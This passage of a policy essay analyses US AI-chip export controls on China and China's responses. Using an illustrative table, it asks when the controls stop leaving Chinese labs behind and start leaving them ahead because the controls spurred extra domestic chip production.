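The United States has tightened and loosened the controls since then. In April 2025 it restricted the H20, another Nvidia chip made for China, and in July it reversed that decision. Chinese regulators then discouraged companies from buying the chip. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers. If Chinese companies expect another reversal, renewed access gives them little reason to stop investing in domestic suppliers.

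In November 2026 the United States tightened its controls to target rented and diverted chips. Shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil now need a US licence, though US companies with data centres there are exempt. Overseas data centres that provide a lot of computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence or face restrictions on future chips. The licence requirement doesn't cover systems used by online retailers and social media companies. Some of China's leading AI developers belong to such companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance, so the effect of the controls may depend heavily on how officials apply this exemption.

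A simple action-reaction account doesn't explain the timing of this rule. AsiaOne reported that the rule came days after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in a scandal connected to Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company under scrutiny for possibly diverting chips to China. Megaspeed says it complies with the law. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule after a dispute with the Commerce Department, which had not blacklisted the company. Kate Koren, a former Commerce official, said the scandal had weakened the argument for selling to China and that policy was moving towards tighter controls. A model that treated the rule purely as a response to Chinese behaviour would misestimate the slope of the American response to China.

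China has imposed counter-controls much faster than it has expanded its own chip production. On December 2, 2024, the United States tightened its chip controls, and the next day China banned exports to the United States of gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics. In September 2025 the United States extended its trade blacklist to companies' subsidiaries, and ten days later China announced wide new controls on rare earths. Both sides suspended these newest measures after Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, that autumn. The rare-earth controls therefore mainly won a concession, which may affect the capability gap more than any shortage of metals.

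American officials were already preparing for a possible Chinese response when Washington announced the November 2026 rule, according to Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026).

### Which estimates decide the sign

The full-round rule is to judge a first move only after adding the rival's response. For chips, that response has a fast part and a slow part. Let 100 be the computing power Chinese labs would have had in a given year without the controls. Suppose the controls alone would remove all of it, but smuggling, renting and better methods quickly restore some. Suppose also that the controls cause extra domestic production, which starts after two years and then rises by a fixed number of points a year. Only the extra production counts, because China would have made some chips anyway.

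The table shows how far Chinese computing power is below (−) or above (+) what it would have been. The numbers are illustrative and were chosen to show where the sign changes.

| Restored quickly | Extra domestic chips per year | Year 1 | Year 5 | Year 10 | Breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | −60 | −30 | +20 | Year 8 |
| 40 | 5 | −60 | −45 | −20 | Year 14 |
| 20 | 10 | −80 | −50 | 0 | Year 10 |
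| 20 | 16 | −80 | −32 | +48 | Year 7 |

The first two rows look the same in year one but have opposite signs in year ten. The sign in year ten depends on whether extra domestic output grows by more or less than 7.5 points a year, and more data on the first year's shortage wouldn't help an analyst predict it.

The last two rows represent stricter enforcement, such as the rule of November 2026. If stricter enforcement cuts the amount restored quickly from 40 to 20 and nothing else changes, the break-even point moves from year 8 to year 10. But if it also convinces China to invest more, so that extra output grows by 16 points a year instead of 10, the break-even point comes in year 7. Stricter enforcement would then make the controls more effective at first but less effective later. The break-even point would stay at year 8 if extra output grew by about 13 points a year.

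These percentages exaggerate the difference in capability. Suppose leading labs' computing power grows fourfold every year. A lab with 60% less computing power than it would otherwise have had is then about eight months behind, because growth takes that long to make up the difference. With 30% less, it is about three months behind, and with 20% more, it is about a month and a half ahead. So in the first row of the table, the controls widen the gap by much more in year one than they narrow it in year ten.

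Fast growth in computing power also makes it hard for domestic chips to catch up. If the computing power that Chinese labs would have had without the controls grows fourfold a year, extra domestic production must also grow fourfold to keep the same share of that total, and eightfold to go from 10% to 20% of it in one year. This is one of the stronger arguments for the controls, although it weakens if growth in computing power slows.

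Other parts of China's response change the dates. The break-even point in the first row comes a year earlier if counter-controls reduce American labs' computing power by a tenth, and a year later if American labs copy the methods behind a quarter of what Chinese labs restored.

### Year one and year ten

Even in the first row, Chinese labs have on average 24% less computing power over the first ten years. People can accept that the controls will eventually lead China to make more chips and still support them, if they expect the most important advances in AI within the next few years. Amodei, who wants to keep the controls, expects powerful systems soon. Someone who expects the competition to last for decades should care much more about the later columns.

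Opponents of the export controls can reply that a lead is more useful if Washington can choose when to create it. If Chinese labs had kept buying American chips, they might have stayed dependent on them, and the United States could have cut them off at a critical moment. This strategy works only if China doesn't anticipate it. China's semiconductor funds of 2014 and 2019 suggest that it was already trying to become less dependent before 2022.

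Later American decisions can also change the sign of the effect at a given date. With two labs and stable linear responses, a lab's later moves change only the size of the total effect. But that result assumes the rival eases off when the pressure eases, and chip factories remain after controls end. In the first row of the table, suppose Washington lifts the controls at the end of year four, when extra domestic output is 20. Chinese labs could then buy American chips again and keep the 20, which would put them ahead of where they would have been without controls from year five instead of year nine. If they bought 20 fewer American chips, they would only be level with where they would have been.

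EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reported that the new licence requirements took effect on November 19, 2026. If the 90-day deadline runs from that date, it falls in February 2027. A study that spring could measure how much rented computing power Chinese companies had lost, but any factories China decided to build because of the rule would not produce chips for years.
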